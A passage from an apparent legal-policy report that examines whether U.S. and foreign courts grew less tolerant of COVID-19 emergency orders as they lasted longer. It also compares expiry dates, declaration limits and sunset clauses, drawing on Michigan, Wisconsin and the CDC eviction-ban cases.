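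He did apply the lenient version to another part of the plan. Some plaintiffs complained that neighboring counties had reopened before theirs, and he answered that a state may reopen county by county without examining each neighborhood.

How long the epidemic had lasted explains little of the result on closures. Two weeks before Stickman ruled, Judge Barclay Surrick of the federal trial court in eastern Pennsylvania dismissed due process claims against some of the same orders, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Federal court finds a number of Pennsylvania's COVID-19 mitigation orders* (2020).

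### A ruling that lost its force

Stickman's decision had practical effect for less than three weeks. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Pennsylvania, suspended it on October 1. That let Wolf enforce the gathering limits again and, in theory, bring back the closures, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Federal judge rules Pennsylvania lockdown and business closure orders violate US Constitution* (2020).

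The Third Circuit did not rule on the appeal, *County of Butler v. Governor of Pennsylvania*, until August 11, 2021. By then the orders had expired, more than 60 percent of Pennsylvanians had received a vaccine, and voters had amended the state constitution to limit the governor's emergency powers. The legislature had used its new authority to end the emergency. The court held that the case was moot, dismissed the appeal, and vacated Stickman's judgment, which left it with no legal effect. Courts generally vacate a judgment when a case becomes moot through no fault of the losing side, because that side can no longer ask a higher court to correct the ruling.

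The businesses argued that the state could issue similar orders again, but they had conceded that the orders expired by their own terms and not in response to the lawsuit. The judges also accepted the state's assurance that public health conditions had changed fundamentally. Judge Kent Jordan agreed with the result but did not think the question was easy. Wolf's administration still claimed that the health secretary could close nonessential businesses without an emergency declaration, and the Delta variant was spreading.

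None of the appeals judges said whether the closures had been lawful. Stickman had ruled against Pennsylvania partly because its restrictions had gone on too long, but the passage of time later freed the state from his ruling. Other judges may still find his reasoning persuasive, though they don't have to follow it.

### Indiana University

In 2021 Indiana University required its students to get vaccinated against COVID-19 before the autumn semester. Students with a religious or medical exemption had to wear masks and take a test twice a week. Eight students sued, claiming that these conditions deprived them of liberty without due process.

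They argued that the danger had passed. According to *Mandatory COVID-19 Vaccine for University Students Survives Federal Court Challenge*, by the law firm Vorys, they claimed that the country had reached herd immunity, meaning that enough people were immune to stop the virus from spreading widely, and that this made masks and tests irrational. The response, apparently from the trial judge, was that expert data contradicted much of this. Holmes had this kind of dispute in mind in *Chastleton*, since it concerned how dangerous the disease still was, not how long officials had had to deal with it. On July 18 the trial judge refused to block the rule.

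The students asked the Seventh Circuit for an injunction during their appeal and lost on August 2, 2021. Judge Easterbrook's short opinion in *Klaassen v. Trustees of Indiana University* did not discuss how long the emergency had lasted. The students argued that courts should defer less than the justices had in *Jacobson*, and he replied that an appeals court must follow Supreme Court precedent.

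Easterbrook considered the case easier than *Jacobson*. Unlike the city of Cambridge in that case, Indiana University allowed religious and medical exemptions. Six of the eight students had claimed the religious exemption, and a seventh was eligible for it. Anyone who still objected could study elsewhere. He compared the rule to tuition, reasoning that Indiana could not take $11,000 from every college-age resident, but its university could charge that much to students who chose to enroll.

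He dealt with masks and testing in a single clause, calling them "not constitutionally problematic". He gave no separate reason, but a mask intrudes on the body much less than an injection does, so a student who cannot defeat a vaccine requirement under this test is unlikely to defeat a mask requirement.

Easterbrook also noted that universities commonly require vaccination against measles, tetanus, meningitis and other diseases even when there is no emergency. If a COVID-19 vaccine rule is lawful for the same reason, upholding it does not depend on emergency deference that courts might withdraw as the emergency continues.

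### *Jacobson* after 120 years

The Los Angeles school district announced in August 2021 that all its employees had to be fully vaccinated by October 15. Employees could apply for religious or medical exemptions, but the district could still bar an exempt employee from the workplace if it could not reduce the risk to others enough. Some employees sued that November, and at least two lost their jobs. The plaintiffs argued that the vaccines reduced symptoms but did not prevent infection or transmission, and were therefore medical treatments rather than vaccines in the traditional sense.

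The trial judge dismissed the claims under *Jacobson* before anyone had presented evidence. At that stage a court must assume the facts in the complaint are true. In 2024 a divided panel of three Ninth Circuit judges revived the case, reasoning that *Jacobson* covered only vaccines that stop a disease from spreading. An eleven-judge panel of the same court then reheard the case and ruled for the district on July 31, 2025.

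Judge Mark Bennett (2025) wrote for the majority in *Health Freedom Defense Fund, Inc. v. Carvalho* that *Jacobson* still binds lower courts and calls for rational basis review. A court should ask whether officials could reasonably have concluded that a vaccine would protect public health and safety, not whether it actually prevents transmission. The district could reasonably have concluded this in August 2021, because two weeks before its announcement the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had reported that vaccinated people were less likely to catch and spread the virus.

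Judge Kenneth Lee, joined by Judge Daniel Collins, would have let the employees present their evidence. He argued that the justices upheld the Cambridge order because almost everybody, including most doctors, believed vaccination prevented the spread of smallpox. If a COVID-19 vaccine helped only the person who received it, he would apply a stricter test. He also wrote that officials had made many mistakes over the previous five years, so judges should be more careful about accepting their claims.

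Lee thought judges should trust officials less once those officials had turned out to be wrong, which could happen at any point in an emergency. Alito's skepticism depended instead on how much time officials had had.

Bennett has the better reading of *Jacobson*, because Henning Jacobson had also offered evidence against the vaccine and Harlan considered it immaterial. Bennett could have relied only on the federal report about transmission, but he also wrote that a mandate can stand even if a vaccine gives no immunity and merely makes the illness milder. Harlan had relied heavily on the danger an unvaccinated person posed to others, so Lee had reason to worry that Bennett's reasoning would also let the government compel ordinary medical treatment.

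The two opinions also treat later evidence differently. Bennett, writing in 2025, asked what officials could reasonably have thought when they made the rule, so breakthrough infections that became common afterwards could not help the employees. Lee would have used that later knowledge to decide which test applied. Neither approach makes the age of the emergency decisive. Los Angeles had dropped its rule in September 2023, so the case did not settle whether a district could keep a mandate for years after the original reasons for it had weakened. The majority held that the case was not moot, because a court could still order the district to give people their old jobs back. Judge John Owens dissented only on that point.

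Bennett supported his use of rational basis review for a vaccine mandate by quoting Gorsuch's remark in the Brooklyn case that Harlan had essentially applied that test in *Jacobson*. Gorsuch's reading had left governments almost unable to rely on *Jacobson* against churches, but it allowed them to rely on it securely against claims about bodily integrity.

Other appeals courts had already reached the same result. Bennett cited decisions from the Second, Third, Sixth and Seventh Circuits that applied *Jacobson* to COVID-19 vaccine rules, and similar outcomes in the First and Fourth. Bexis (2025), writing on a blog by lawyers who defend drug companies, concluded that *Jacobson* had held up "pretty well" in the pandemic. Bexis is an interested party, but the description is fair for the vaccine cases.

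### Requests to overrule it

The Los Angeles employees went to the Supreme Court. Health Freedom Defense Fund's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) argued that if *Jacobson* limits courts to rational basis review, the justices should overrule it or confine it to its facts. The petition relied on later decisions that recognize a person's interest in refusing unwanted medical treatment, such as *Cruzan* (1990), a case about life support. Twelve states backed the request in the Office of the Texas Attorney General's *Brief for the States of Texas, Alabama, Alaska, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa* (2026) and others.

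The justices declined to hear the case on May 18, 2026 (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Justices Deny Review of Los Angeles Schools’ Vaccine Mandate*). In March they had rejected a petition from police officers who also wanted them to limit or overturn *Jacobson* (Mealey's, 2026, *High Court Denies Police Officers’ Petition To Review COVID Shot Data Suit*). On June 1 they declined to hear health workers' case against Washington state and a nonprofit healthcare system, which left another Ninth Circuit ruling in place (Hoff, 2026, *High Court Turns Away Health Workers' Vaccine Mandate Case*).

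A refusal to hear a case leaves *Jacobson* binding on every lower court, although it does not mean the justices agreed with the ruling under appeal. Judges have continued to apply *Jacobson* through *Carvalho*. *Brock Appendix* (2026), part of a later filing at the Supreme Court, reprints a ruling that rejected claims about drugs authorized for emergency use. The judges again applied rational basis review to the due process and equal protection claims, years after the emergency that led to the authorizations.

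## Whether courts grew less tolerant, and whether time was the cause

Federal courts as a whole ruled against governments more often at the start of the pandemic than later. They struck down pandemic orders in 30.4 percent of cases in the spring of 2020 and in 10.8 percent later on, according to Posner and Mok (2021), in *During covid, judges’ partisan splits become clear*. Lawyers often describe the reverse pattern, in which courts deferred at first and became less deferential over time, and Alito recommended that judges behave that way. At the Supreme Court, though, the justices did appear less deferential to governments by the end of 2020 than they had been at first, according to Shapiro and Moccia (2022), in *Lessons From Justices Evolving Approach To COVID Rulings*.

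### Counting the losses

Posner and Mok published these figures in a newspaper opinion piece in August 2021. They examined more than 150 federal cases from March 2020 through June 2021 in which people challenged health orders on nonreligious grounds, and added 38 cases about religion collected by another law professor, Zalman Rothschild. Governments lost about 20 percent of the combined total. For the overall rate to be that low, about half of the rulings must have come in spring 2020.

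They don't give the number of cases in either period or say when spring ended. They write that religious organizations won 37.4 percent of the time, but 14 wins out of 38 would be 36.8 percent, and 15 would be 39.5 percent. They may have counted judges' votes or separate claims for that figure instead of cases.

Mok and Posner's law review article, which leaves out the religion cases, found that governments lost 14.2 percent of the time in rulings through January 27, 2022. In an earlier draft, which stopped at the end of June 2021, the figure was 13.7 percent. Another seven months of rulings therefore barely changed the overall loss rate. This is some evidence against the idea that courts steadily lost patience, though how much depends on how many rulings those months added.

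The fall from 30.4 to 10.8 percent doesn't show that judges became more deferential either, because the kinds of claims changed. In the first weeks, many plaintiffs were abortion providers, and courts struck down several bans on abortion as a nonessential procedure, as Fox Business' *Challenges to COVID-19 lockdowns have been mostly losing in court* reports. Most of those bans were gone by May. Many later plaintiffs were business owners, students and employees, whose claims usually got rational basis review. The invented numbers below show how such a change can affect the overall rate.

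| | Spring | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion and worship claims | 28 of 50 win | 5 of 8 win |
| Business claims | 2 of 50 win | 6 of 92 win |
| All claims | 30 of 100 win | 11 of 100 win |

Both kinds of plaintiff win more often in the later period, so the judges have probably become stricter with governments. The overall win rate still falls by almost two thirds because few of the plaintiffs with strong claims are left.

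Governments also react to rulings. Vladeck reports in *The Most-Favored Right* that after the Supreme Court blocked New York's caps, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado lifted his own limits on worship and cited the decision. When a governor withdraws a rule that a court would probably have struck down, the later statistics include one fewer likely government loss. Plaintiffs can also lower the rate of government losses if a famous victory encourages their lawyers to file weaker suits.

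Vladeck objects to the article's data and to its treatment of interim rulings as verdicts on legality. For the Supreme Court, Mok and Posner counted only four rulings, those that had a majority opinion and concerned neither religion nor elections. He thinks this "radically undercounts" the Court's work, since most of its interventions were about religion and it usually grants emergency relief without a majority opinion. The omission matters here because the Court's rulings changed most on worship. Treating interim rulings as verdicts on legality matters too, because a judge deciding whether to block an order may consider how much harm blocking it would do as well as whether it is probably unlawful, and that harm depends on how many people are infected that month.

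In the study covering the longest period, Michelle Mello, David Jiang and Wendy Parmet reviewed only decisions from March 2020 through March 2023 in which a challenger won on at least one claim. Stanford Health Policy's *US Court Rulings Constrain Public Health Powers During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports that they found 112 successful suits out of more than 1,000 filed, a success rate of at most about 11 percent. Without the dates of the losing suits, these figures cannot show whether that rate rose or fell.

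Most of the 112 winners claimed either that an order violated religious liberty or that an official had exceeded the powers a legislature had granted. In principle, how long an emergency has lasted doesn't affect the second kind of claim, because a statute authorizes the same orders in the fifteenth month as in the first. Mello criticizes many of these rulings, but she accepts part of Alito's argument. She thinks judges can reasonably demand clear evidence for a burdensome order as an emergency continues and officials learn more.

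### The judges' appointing presidents

The data show more clearly which judges ruled against governments. *Free Exercise Partisanship* (Rothschild 2020) surveyed federal rulings on religious challenges to bans on gatherings. No Democratic appointee sided with the worshippers, while 66 percent of Republican appointees did. Among them, the share was 82 percent for Donald Trump's appointees.

Rothschild also collected free-exercise cases from 2016 onward and found that the partisan gap was already growing before the pandemic, so lockdown fatigue cannot have caused that earlier growth. He argues that the law's deep ambiguity allowed the gap to develop. The choice of comparator is an obvious example, because precedent gave judges little guidance on it.

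These percentages don't show which judges were wrong. Posner and Mok blame the judges who struck down limits on worship. In *Judging Values* (2025), Hildabrand faults the judges who upheld the limits and thinks the cases should have been simple. Some judges departed from the pattern. In October 2020, Eric Komitee, a Trump appointee in Brooklyn, refused the diocese's first request to block New York's caps, citing Roberts's concurrence from May. A month later the Second Circuit turned the diocese down too, over a dissent by Michael Park, another Trump appointee.

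Churches kept losing in the lower courts until late November 2020, when the Supreme Court's Brooklyn ruling "effectively interred" the May concurrence, as Blackman puts it. They did not win more often in September than in June, as they should have if judges had gradually lost patience. A Baptist church in Washington, D.C., won an injunction in October, but federal law there requires strict scrutiny even of neutral rules that substantially burden religion, so its win did not depend on judges losing patience. The November change came suddenly and from the Supreme Court, so the justices' votes are the best evidence of what caused it.

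### Who changed sides

In a December 2021 dissent about a New York vaccine rule, Gorsuch wrote that "as days gave way to weeks and weeks to months" the Court stopped tolerating discrimination against religion.

The table shows how each justice voted in the five main worship cases. "Block" means the justice would have blocked the limit, and "keep" means the justice would have left it in force. The February 2021 column covers only California's ban on indoor services, not its attendance cap or singing ban.

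| Justice | California, May 2020 | Nevada, July 2020 | New York, Nov. 2020 | California, Feb. 2021 | California homes, April 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thomas | Block | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Alito | Block | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Gorsuch | Block | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Kavanaugh | Block | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Roberts | Keep | Keep | Keep | Block | Keep |
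| Breyer | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Sotomayor | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Kagan | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Ginsburg | Keep | Keep | | | |
| Barrett | | | Block | Block | Block |

Only Roberts changed sides, and he changed back two months later. Four justices wanted to block California's cap when the emergency was less than three months old. Four others still voted to keep the state's household limit after more than a year. Gorsuch's "we" is misleading because he had never voted to tolerate the limits.

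The obvious explanation is that Barrett replaced Ginsburg, who died on September 18, 2020. Barrett joined the Court on October 27, and the Brooklyn ruling came on her thirtieth day. Vladeck writes that the reversal happened "virtually overnight" and that only this replacement made it possible. Bloomberg Law's *Roberts Holds Line on Judicial Second-Guessing of Covid Orders* reports that Roberts was the only justice who was in the majority every time in the Court's early COVID-19 rulings, including those on businesses and elections. After Barrett joined, the other conservatives could form a majority without him.

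The change of justice decided two of the three later cases. If Ginsburg had lived and kept voting as she did in May and July, New York's caps and California's three-household limit would both have survived five to four. California's indoor ban would still have fallen, because Roberts found it extreme and voted against it.

The four justices who dissented in May 2020 had also wanted to change the law on religion before the pandemic. In 1999 Alito, then an appeals judge, ruled for two Muslim police officers in Newark whose department allowed beards for medical reasons but not for religious ones. In 2021 *Tandon* turned much the same reasoning into a national rule. In 2019 Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh joined an opinion hinting that the Court should reconsider *Smith*, the peyote case. On February 24, 2020, before any state had closed its churches, the Court agreed to hear a case in which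 a Catholic foster care agency asked it to overrule *Smith*.

The new majority was more sympathetic to churches and also more willing to grant emergency injunctions. The Court had issued only four between September 2005, when Roberts became chief justice, and May 2020. According to Vladeck, the majority in the Brooklyn case used the weaker standard that trial judges apply at the start of a lawsuit, and never explained why it did not ask whether the right was "indisputably clear", a requirement Roberts had relied on in May.

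How Barrett would have voted in May 2020 is unknown. She might have deferred to California then and lost patience by November, as the usual account suggests, but there is no earlier vote of hers to compare. In February 2021 she agreed with Gorsuch's passage about temporary measures that never end, though the Brooklyn opinion she joined did not rely on how long the emergency had lasted.

### Harsher limits in New York

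New York's caps were clearly more severe than California's had been in May, as Roberts and Kavanaugh both pointed out.

But the severity of New York's caps cannot explain why the outcome changed. The four justices who wanted to block California's looser cap would have blocked New York's whenever the case reached them. Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan would have left even New York's caps in place. Roberts was troubled by their severity but still voted against an injunction. The remaining explanation is again Barrett's vote.

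The Court then applied the Brooklyn ruling outside New York. Eight days later, in an unusual order, it set aside a trial court's refusal to help a Pasadena church that was challenging California's limits, and told the trial court to reconsider in light of the Brooklyn ruling. No justice publicly dissented. On December 15 the Court issued similar orders in cases from New Jersey and Colorado, although Colorado had already lifted its caps.

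The Pasadena order shows that the justices did not regard New York's caps as a special case. Vladeck reads it as a strong hint that the Court was ready to reverse its May decision. That overstates the reversal, because California had since banned indoor services in much of the state, so the trial court had to reconsider a harsher rule than the one the justices had allowed.

The severity of the restrictions matters more in explaining the February 2021 ruling. The San Diego church had room for 600 people and usually drew 200 to 300. It could admit 100 when it lost in May 2020, and California could still limit it to 25 percent of capacity, or 150 people, after it won in February 2021. The attendance limit the Court would tolerate had changed rather little.

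Kavanaugh became less willing to block this cap over time, which is the opposite of losing patience. In May 2020 he wanted to block a limit of 25 percent or 100 people. Nine months later, three colleagues would have lifted the 25 percent cap, but he did not join them. By then most shops in the strictest areas had the same cap, so the state was no longer treating churches worse on that point. His votes are much better explained by how the state treated churches compared with shops than by how long the restrictions had lasted.

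### Casinos and acupuncturists

The reopening of businesses, which gave churches more to compare themselves with, does not easily explain why they won in November 2020. In July, a Nevada church had lost by five votes to four even though it could compare itself with casinos that held thousands of people, probably the best comparator in any of these cases. In November the majority pointed to acupuncturists and campgrounds. The comparison was weaker, if anything, but a fifth justice now accepted it.

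Once that majority existed, a state's treatment of comparable secular activities does explain which limits on worship survived. The Supreme Court blocked California's ban on indoor worship, which did not apply to shops, but left in place the 25 percent capacity cap, which also applied to most shops. In February 2021, a governor could have judged whether a limit on worship was likely to last by reading the state's list of exemptions, but the date would have helped little.

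In December 2020 the Court still turned away a challenge to a Kentucky order that had stopped in-person teaching at every school, religious or secular. Shapiro and Moccia explain that it did so partly because the order would soon expire. They take this as a sign that the Court was weighing each case carefully, even while it deferred less overall.

### Deference outside the worship cases

*The United States Supreme Court and the Legacy of the Health Emergency* (Falorni, 2024) finds that the justices often still deferred to officials in cases about other rights, which suggests that they hadn't lost patience with officials in general. In October 2020 the Court let South Carolina require a witness for absentee ballots, and Kavanaugh repeated Roberts's language from May about leaving public health to accountable officials. In January 2021, seven weeks after the Brooklyn ruling, the Court let the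 Food and Drug Administration make patients collect an abortion pill in person. Roberts wrote that "courts owe significant deference to the politically accountable entities" that have expertise in public health.

Falorni calls this inconsistent. The kind of right at stake seems to have mattered more than when the court ruled, but the cases also differ in other ways. Judges have a separate rule against changing election procedures shortly before a vote, so the South Carolina case may be weak evidence of how they rule in epidemics. In the abortion case, officials had declined to relax an older rule, whereas the churches were challenging new restrictions.

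A majority did rely on elapsed time in August 2021, when it blocked the federal ban on evictions by six votes to three. The government had warned of the harm that mass evictions would cause as the Delta variant spread. According to Vladeck, the majority responded that the government had already had a long time to reduce that harm. He objects that this avoided the question of how much harm there would be. He has a point, since a tenant who loses her home is no better off because officials had months to prepare. But the majority's response is quite close to Alito's argument, and the case concerned property, so the equal-treatment rule for religion played no role.

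Even there, the justices ruled against the eviction ban mainly because Congress had not clearly given the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention the power to impose it, not because of the time that had passed. They considered the government's months of preparation only when deciding whether to leave the ban in place anyway.

### Germany and New Zealand

Courts abroad offer a partial check on whether time was the cause, because they dealt with the same virus without Barrett's appointment. Falorni describes a common pattern in continental Europe, where courts deferred while knowledge was scarce, then reviewed measures somewhat more strictly as evidence accumulated. This suggests that time can have some effect of its own, though the German data are mixed.

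Berger (2022), in *Proportionality, Evidence and the COVID-19-Jurisprudence in Germany*, reviews two statistical studies of Germany's administrative courts. Andrea Klafki found that challengers won more often as summer 2020 went on, but her data stop at the end of October, just as the second lockdown began. Kruse and Langner used software to analyze rulings from March 2020 through September 2021. They found that claims based on liberty succeeded about 18 percent of the time, the same rate as before the pandemic. Berger warns that a constant rate can hide a change, for instance if demonstrators win their cases while theaters and schools stay closed. American success rates can hide changes in the same way.

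He also describes two rulings by the highest administrative court in the state of Saxony-Anhalt. On October 27, 2020, it ruled for a hotel owner who challenged a rule requiring guests from high-infection areas to show a recent negative test. The judges said officials must review restrictions "particularly rigorously" as they last longer. On November 4, the same court upheld the complete closure of hotels. Infections had been rising since September, and health offices could not trace most of them on either date.

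In between, on October 28, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the state governments had agreed on a new lockdown. Berger concludes that the judges adopted the national government's view of the risk. That may be right, but the rules for comparable businesses had changed too. In October the judges had reasoned that the state accepted some risk of infection by leaving bars and sports facilities open. The new lockdown closed restaurants and gyms as well as hotels, so a hotel owner could no longer cite them. Berger himself notes that challengers in Germany often won because of unequal treatment and less often because a measure went too far, much as in the United States.

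Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld school closures in November 2021, after a full proceeding that gave it more time to examine the evidence than courts have in urgent cases. Parliament had passed the law behind the closures that April, more than a year into the epidemic, and the burden on children had grown with every closure. The judges still gave priority to protecting life and health. The ruling suggests that courts do not automatically become less tolerant as time passes. If they did, a long closure reviewed in a full proceeding should have been among the first measures struck down.

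In New Zealand, the duration at issue was how long individual citizens had waited to come home. Citizens returning from abroad had to go through managed isolation, and from September 2021 the government allocated scarce rooms through an online lobby that put applicants in random order. Stranded citizens sued. In *Grounded Kiwis Group v Minister of Health*, decided in April 2022, Justice Jillian Mallon of the High Court accepted that the government could justify requiring isolation. But she held that the allocation system had unjustifiably limited some citizens' right to return, because it made no allowance for how long a person had already been trying and its exceptions for emergencies were narrow. She did not treat the age of the epidemic, which was well into its second year during the months she examined, as a reason to reject isolation itself.

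## Expiry dates, renewals and sunset clauses in emergency law

American judges seldom said how long a pandemic power could last. Gorsuch thought that by November 2020 officials could no longer use the newness of the emergency as an excuse, and Alito thought four months was long enough to write better rules, but neither set a time limit that a governor could plan around. Legislatures do set limits, and a statute can end an emergency power after 28 days or two years regardless of what judges think. Anyone drafting a power to halt AI development has to decide whether it should expire this way. The four common kinds of time limit differ mainly in who must act to keep the power in force.

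### Four devices

Order expiry means that a particular order ends on a set date unless someone renews it. Governor Abbott's 2020 limit on medical procedures in Texas ran for a month. When such an order runs out, the official who signed it can usually sign another without having to persuade anyone else, though he does have to decide again whether to impose it.

The emergency declaration can expire too, and the orders that depend on it then lose their legal basis. Who can renew the declaration matters more than how many days it lasts. Some statutes let the governor renew it alone, while others allow only the legislature to do so.

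A sunset clause ends a statute, or a power it grants, on a set date unless the legislature re-enacts it. The Washington rent law at issue in *Chastleton* had a two-year limit, so Congress had to vote each time it wanted to extend it. If Congress had done nothing, the rent commission would have lost its powers even if rents were still rising.

A statute can also require periodic review of the power, for instance through a debate or a published report. This is the weakest device, because the power continues even if nobody carries out the review.

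| Device | Who must act to keep the power alive | If nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order expiry | Usually the official who issued the order | The order ends, but the official can issue another |
| Expiry of the declared emergency | The executive or the legislature, depending on the statute | Every order that rests on the declaration ends |
| Sunset clause | The legislature, by passing a new law | The power is gone, for this emergency and the next |
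| Duty to review | Nobody | The power continues |

### Michigan's two statutes

Michigan had two emergency statutes in 2020. Under the Emergency Management Act of 1976, the governor had to end a declared emergency after 28 days unless both houses of the legislature approved an extension. Under the Emergency Powers of the Governor Act of 1945, the governor's powers lasted until the governor declared the emergency over.

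Governor Whitmer declared an emergency under both acts on March 10. In April she asked the legislature for 70 more days, and it gave her until April 30. On that day she ended the declaration under the 1976 act, as the act required, and immediately issued a new one under the same act for the same epidemic. She also announced that the emergency under the 1945 act was continuing.

On October 2, 2020, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court* that Governor Whitmer could not use the 1976 act to extend an emergency past 28 days by declaring it again. All seven justices agreed. Whitmer had pointed out that under the act a governor "shall" declare an emergency whenever she finds one, and the epidemic had not ended. The court answered that this duty arises once for each emergency. Otherwise a governor could avoid the 28-day limit indefinitely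 by signing a new declaration every four weeks.

Whitmer also called the limit an unlawful "legislative veto". In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court had struck down a law that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision by its own vote. The Michigan justices replied that their legislature had granted a power for a limited time and then declined to extend it, without cancelling anything. The distinction matters to drafters because a legislature can let a time-limited power expire without a vote, but to take back a power with no end date, it may need the executive's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

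The 1945 act had no time limit. The medical providers who sued argued that a real emergency must be short, so COVID-19 no longer counted after six months. The court rejected this argument. Justice Stephen Markman wrote that a fire that has burned for months is still urgent, and that "an emergency is an emergency for as long as it persists as an emergency." The same opinion went on to rule against the governor.

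Whitmer lost because four of the seven justices held that the act gave her the legislature's power with almost no instructions for using it. The act required only that her orders be "reasonable" and that she consider them "necessary" to protect life and property or control the emergency. She had relied on it to keep people at home, close bowling alleys and libraries, and stop shops from selling furniture and paint.

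Markman considered duration part of how much power the act granted. He accepted that an unlawful grant is still unlawful if it lasts two days, and that courts had rarely treated duration as decisive. But he thought indefinite power was larger than temporary power and so required more precise instructions from the legislature. Chief Justice Bridget McCormack, in dissent, thought the act's instructions were as precise as the subject allowed.

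A 28-day limit might have saved the 1945 act, though Markman did not say so in the opinion. He cited several cases in which courts had upheld broad powers partly because they were temporary. One concerned the US attorney general's power to ban a new drug for a limited period. But the statute granting that power also listed facts the attorney general had to consider, such as the pattern of abuse, and Markman relied on the list as well.

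The court could not read the 28-day limit into the 1945 act, because the legislature had specified in 1976 that the new law must not restrict the governor's powers under the older one. Within days of the ruling, Michigan's health department reissued many of the restrictions under the state's public health code, which had no 28-day limit either. A time limit in one statute does little if officials can impose the same restrictions under another.

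### Wisconsin, in the ninth week

On April 16, 2020, Andrea Palm, the head of Wisconsin's health department, ordered residents to stay at home until May 26. She also banned non-essential travel and closed non-essential businesses. Violators faced up to 30 days in jail, a $250 fine or both. The legislature sued on April 21.

In *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* (2020), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that most of the state's stay-at-home order was unenforceable. The ruling came on May 13, about two months after the governor declared an emergency and 13 days before the order was due to expire. The majority held that Andrea Palm, the state health official who issued the order, had skipped the emergency rulemaking procedure required by state law, and that the health statute did not let her confine everybody to their homes or close businesses across the state.

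Palm argued that the order was not a "rule" because it dealt with one situation for a limited time. The majority disagreed because the order covered everyone in Wisconsin. Its expiry date did not excuse Palm from the legal step required to issue a rule.

The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2020) reports that no court had ended another state's stay-at-home order, and that the ruling did not depend on any claim about individual liberty. Sixteen days later, Roberts voted to leave California's attendance cap in place and wrote about trusting accountable officials. That early deference applies to how an official uses a power. It did not protect Palm on the question of whether she had the power at all, which a challenger can raise as easily in the first week of an emergency as in the fiftieth.

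Officials could in principle repair the defect in Wisconsin's stay-at-home order. But Governor Tony Evers said agreeing on new rules with the legislature could take weeks, by which time the "ship may have sailed" (ABA Journal, *Wisconsin Supreme Court strikes down state stay-at-home order issued by health official*).

Evers could also declare an emergency himself for up to 60 days, which the legislature could extend or revoke. His first declaration lapsed on May 11, 2020, without an extension. He declared a second emergency on July 30, a third in September, and more after that. When the legislature revoked one, he declared another the same day.

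In March 2021 the state's supreme court held, again by four to three, that the governor could not keep declaring emergencies over the same disease, even though 80 days had separated his first and second. Justice Brian Hagedorn (2021), writing for the majority in *Fabick v. Evers*, read the statute as letting the legislature end an emergency "even when the underlying occurrence creating the emergency remains a threat." He declined to consider whether this left the governor with enough power to fight the virus.

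Hagedorn based his 2021 vote on the statute's numerical time limit, which he thought settled the case. He had dissented in *Palm* ten months earlier, so his vote could look as if he had lost patience, but that was not the reason he gave.

The declarations that the plaintiff first challenged had expired by the time the court ruled, but it decided the case anyway, partly because an appeal can seldom finish within 60 days. Short orders can be hard to challenge if courts dismiss cases once the orders expire. The Pennsylvania businesses that won against Governor Wolf before Judge Stickman had their win overturned on appeal because the orders had expired.

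### The eviction ban

The federal eviction ban is the clearest test of how much an expiry date matters in court, because the Supreme Court considered it twice in two months.

Congress began the federal eviction moratorium in March 2020 with a 120-day ban covering properties that had federal assistance or federally backed loans. The time limit was a sunset clause. The ban expired in July, and Congress did not renew it.

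In September the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued a broader eviction ban on residential property nationwide, with fines of up to $250,000 and a year in jail for violators. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*, the ban aimed to prevent homelessness and crowded housing, where the virus spreads more easily. The agency relied on a 1944 statute that lets it make regulations it considers necessary to stop disease from crossing state lines.

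| Ban due to end | Who set the date |
| --- | --- |
| July 2020 | Congress |
| December 31, 2020 | CDC |
| January 31, 2021 | Congress |
| March 31, 2021 | CDC |
| June 30, 2021 | CDC |
| July 31, 2021 | CDC |
| October 3, 2021 | CDC, in a new order |

A federal trial judge held on May 5, 2021, that the agency had no power to do this, but suspended the judgment during the appeal. Landlords asked the Supreme Court to lift the suspension, and on June 29 the Court refused by five votes to four.

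Justice Kavanaugh cast the deciding vote to leave the CDC's eviction ban in place in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*, although he agreed that the agency had exceeded its authority. In a one-paragraph concurrence, Kavanaugh (2021) explained that the CDC planned to end the ban on July 31, and that a few more weeks would let officials distribute rental aid in a more orderly way. He added that any extension beyond that date would need new legislation.

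Congress did not pass a law extending the CDC's eviction ban, which expired on July 31, 2021. On August 3, the CDC issued another ban for counties with substantial or high transmission. The U.S. Supreme Court ended it on August 26 in *Alabama Assn. of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Servs* (2021), with three justices dissenting. The unsigned opinion described the new ban as indistinguishable from the old one except that it covered a slightly narrower area. The majority wrote that Congress had to specifically authorize the ban for it to continue.

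Kavanaugh's view of the law had not changed between the two rulings, but the danger had grown. The Delta variant was spreading, and the country had about 150,000 new cases a day. Breyer pointed out in dissent that fewer than 20 percent of counties would have met the new order's criteria in late June, while over 90 percent did by late August. If courts deferred more when the danger was greater, the ban should have been more likely to survive in August.

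The expiry date explains Kavanaugh's June vote only because he believed the ban would end then. July 31 was 32 days away when he voted to wait, and the August order had a similar 38 days left when the Court ruled against it. By then the agency had extended or replaced its ban four times. Roberts also voted to leave the ban in place in June and did not dissent in August, but he gave no reasons either time.

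Other rulings fit this pattern fairly well. An approaching end date helped Kentucky keep its school closures in December 2020, but it did not save California's limit on home gatherings in April 2021, after officials there had repeatedly changed their rules. Courts may give some leeway to an official who keeps to a published end date, but they give little weight to a new date after several extensions.

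The June ruling left landlords under the ban for another month, even though five justices apparently considered it unlawful. An agency could exploit such rulings by issuing a series of short orders, so that the one in force was always about to expire. Kavanaugh prevented this by stating in advance what he would require the next time.

Both sides also relied on Congress's actions but drew opposite conclusions from them. Breyer noted that when Congress extended the CDC's ban for a month in December 2020, it named the 1944 statute, which suggested that it accepted the agency's reading. The majority stressed that Congress knew in July that a further extension would almost surely need new legislation, and still did not act. Passing an extension in July would have removed the main legal objection.

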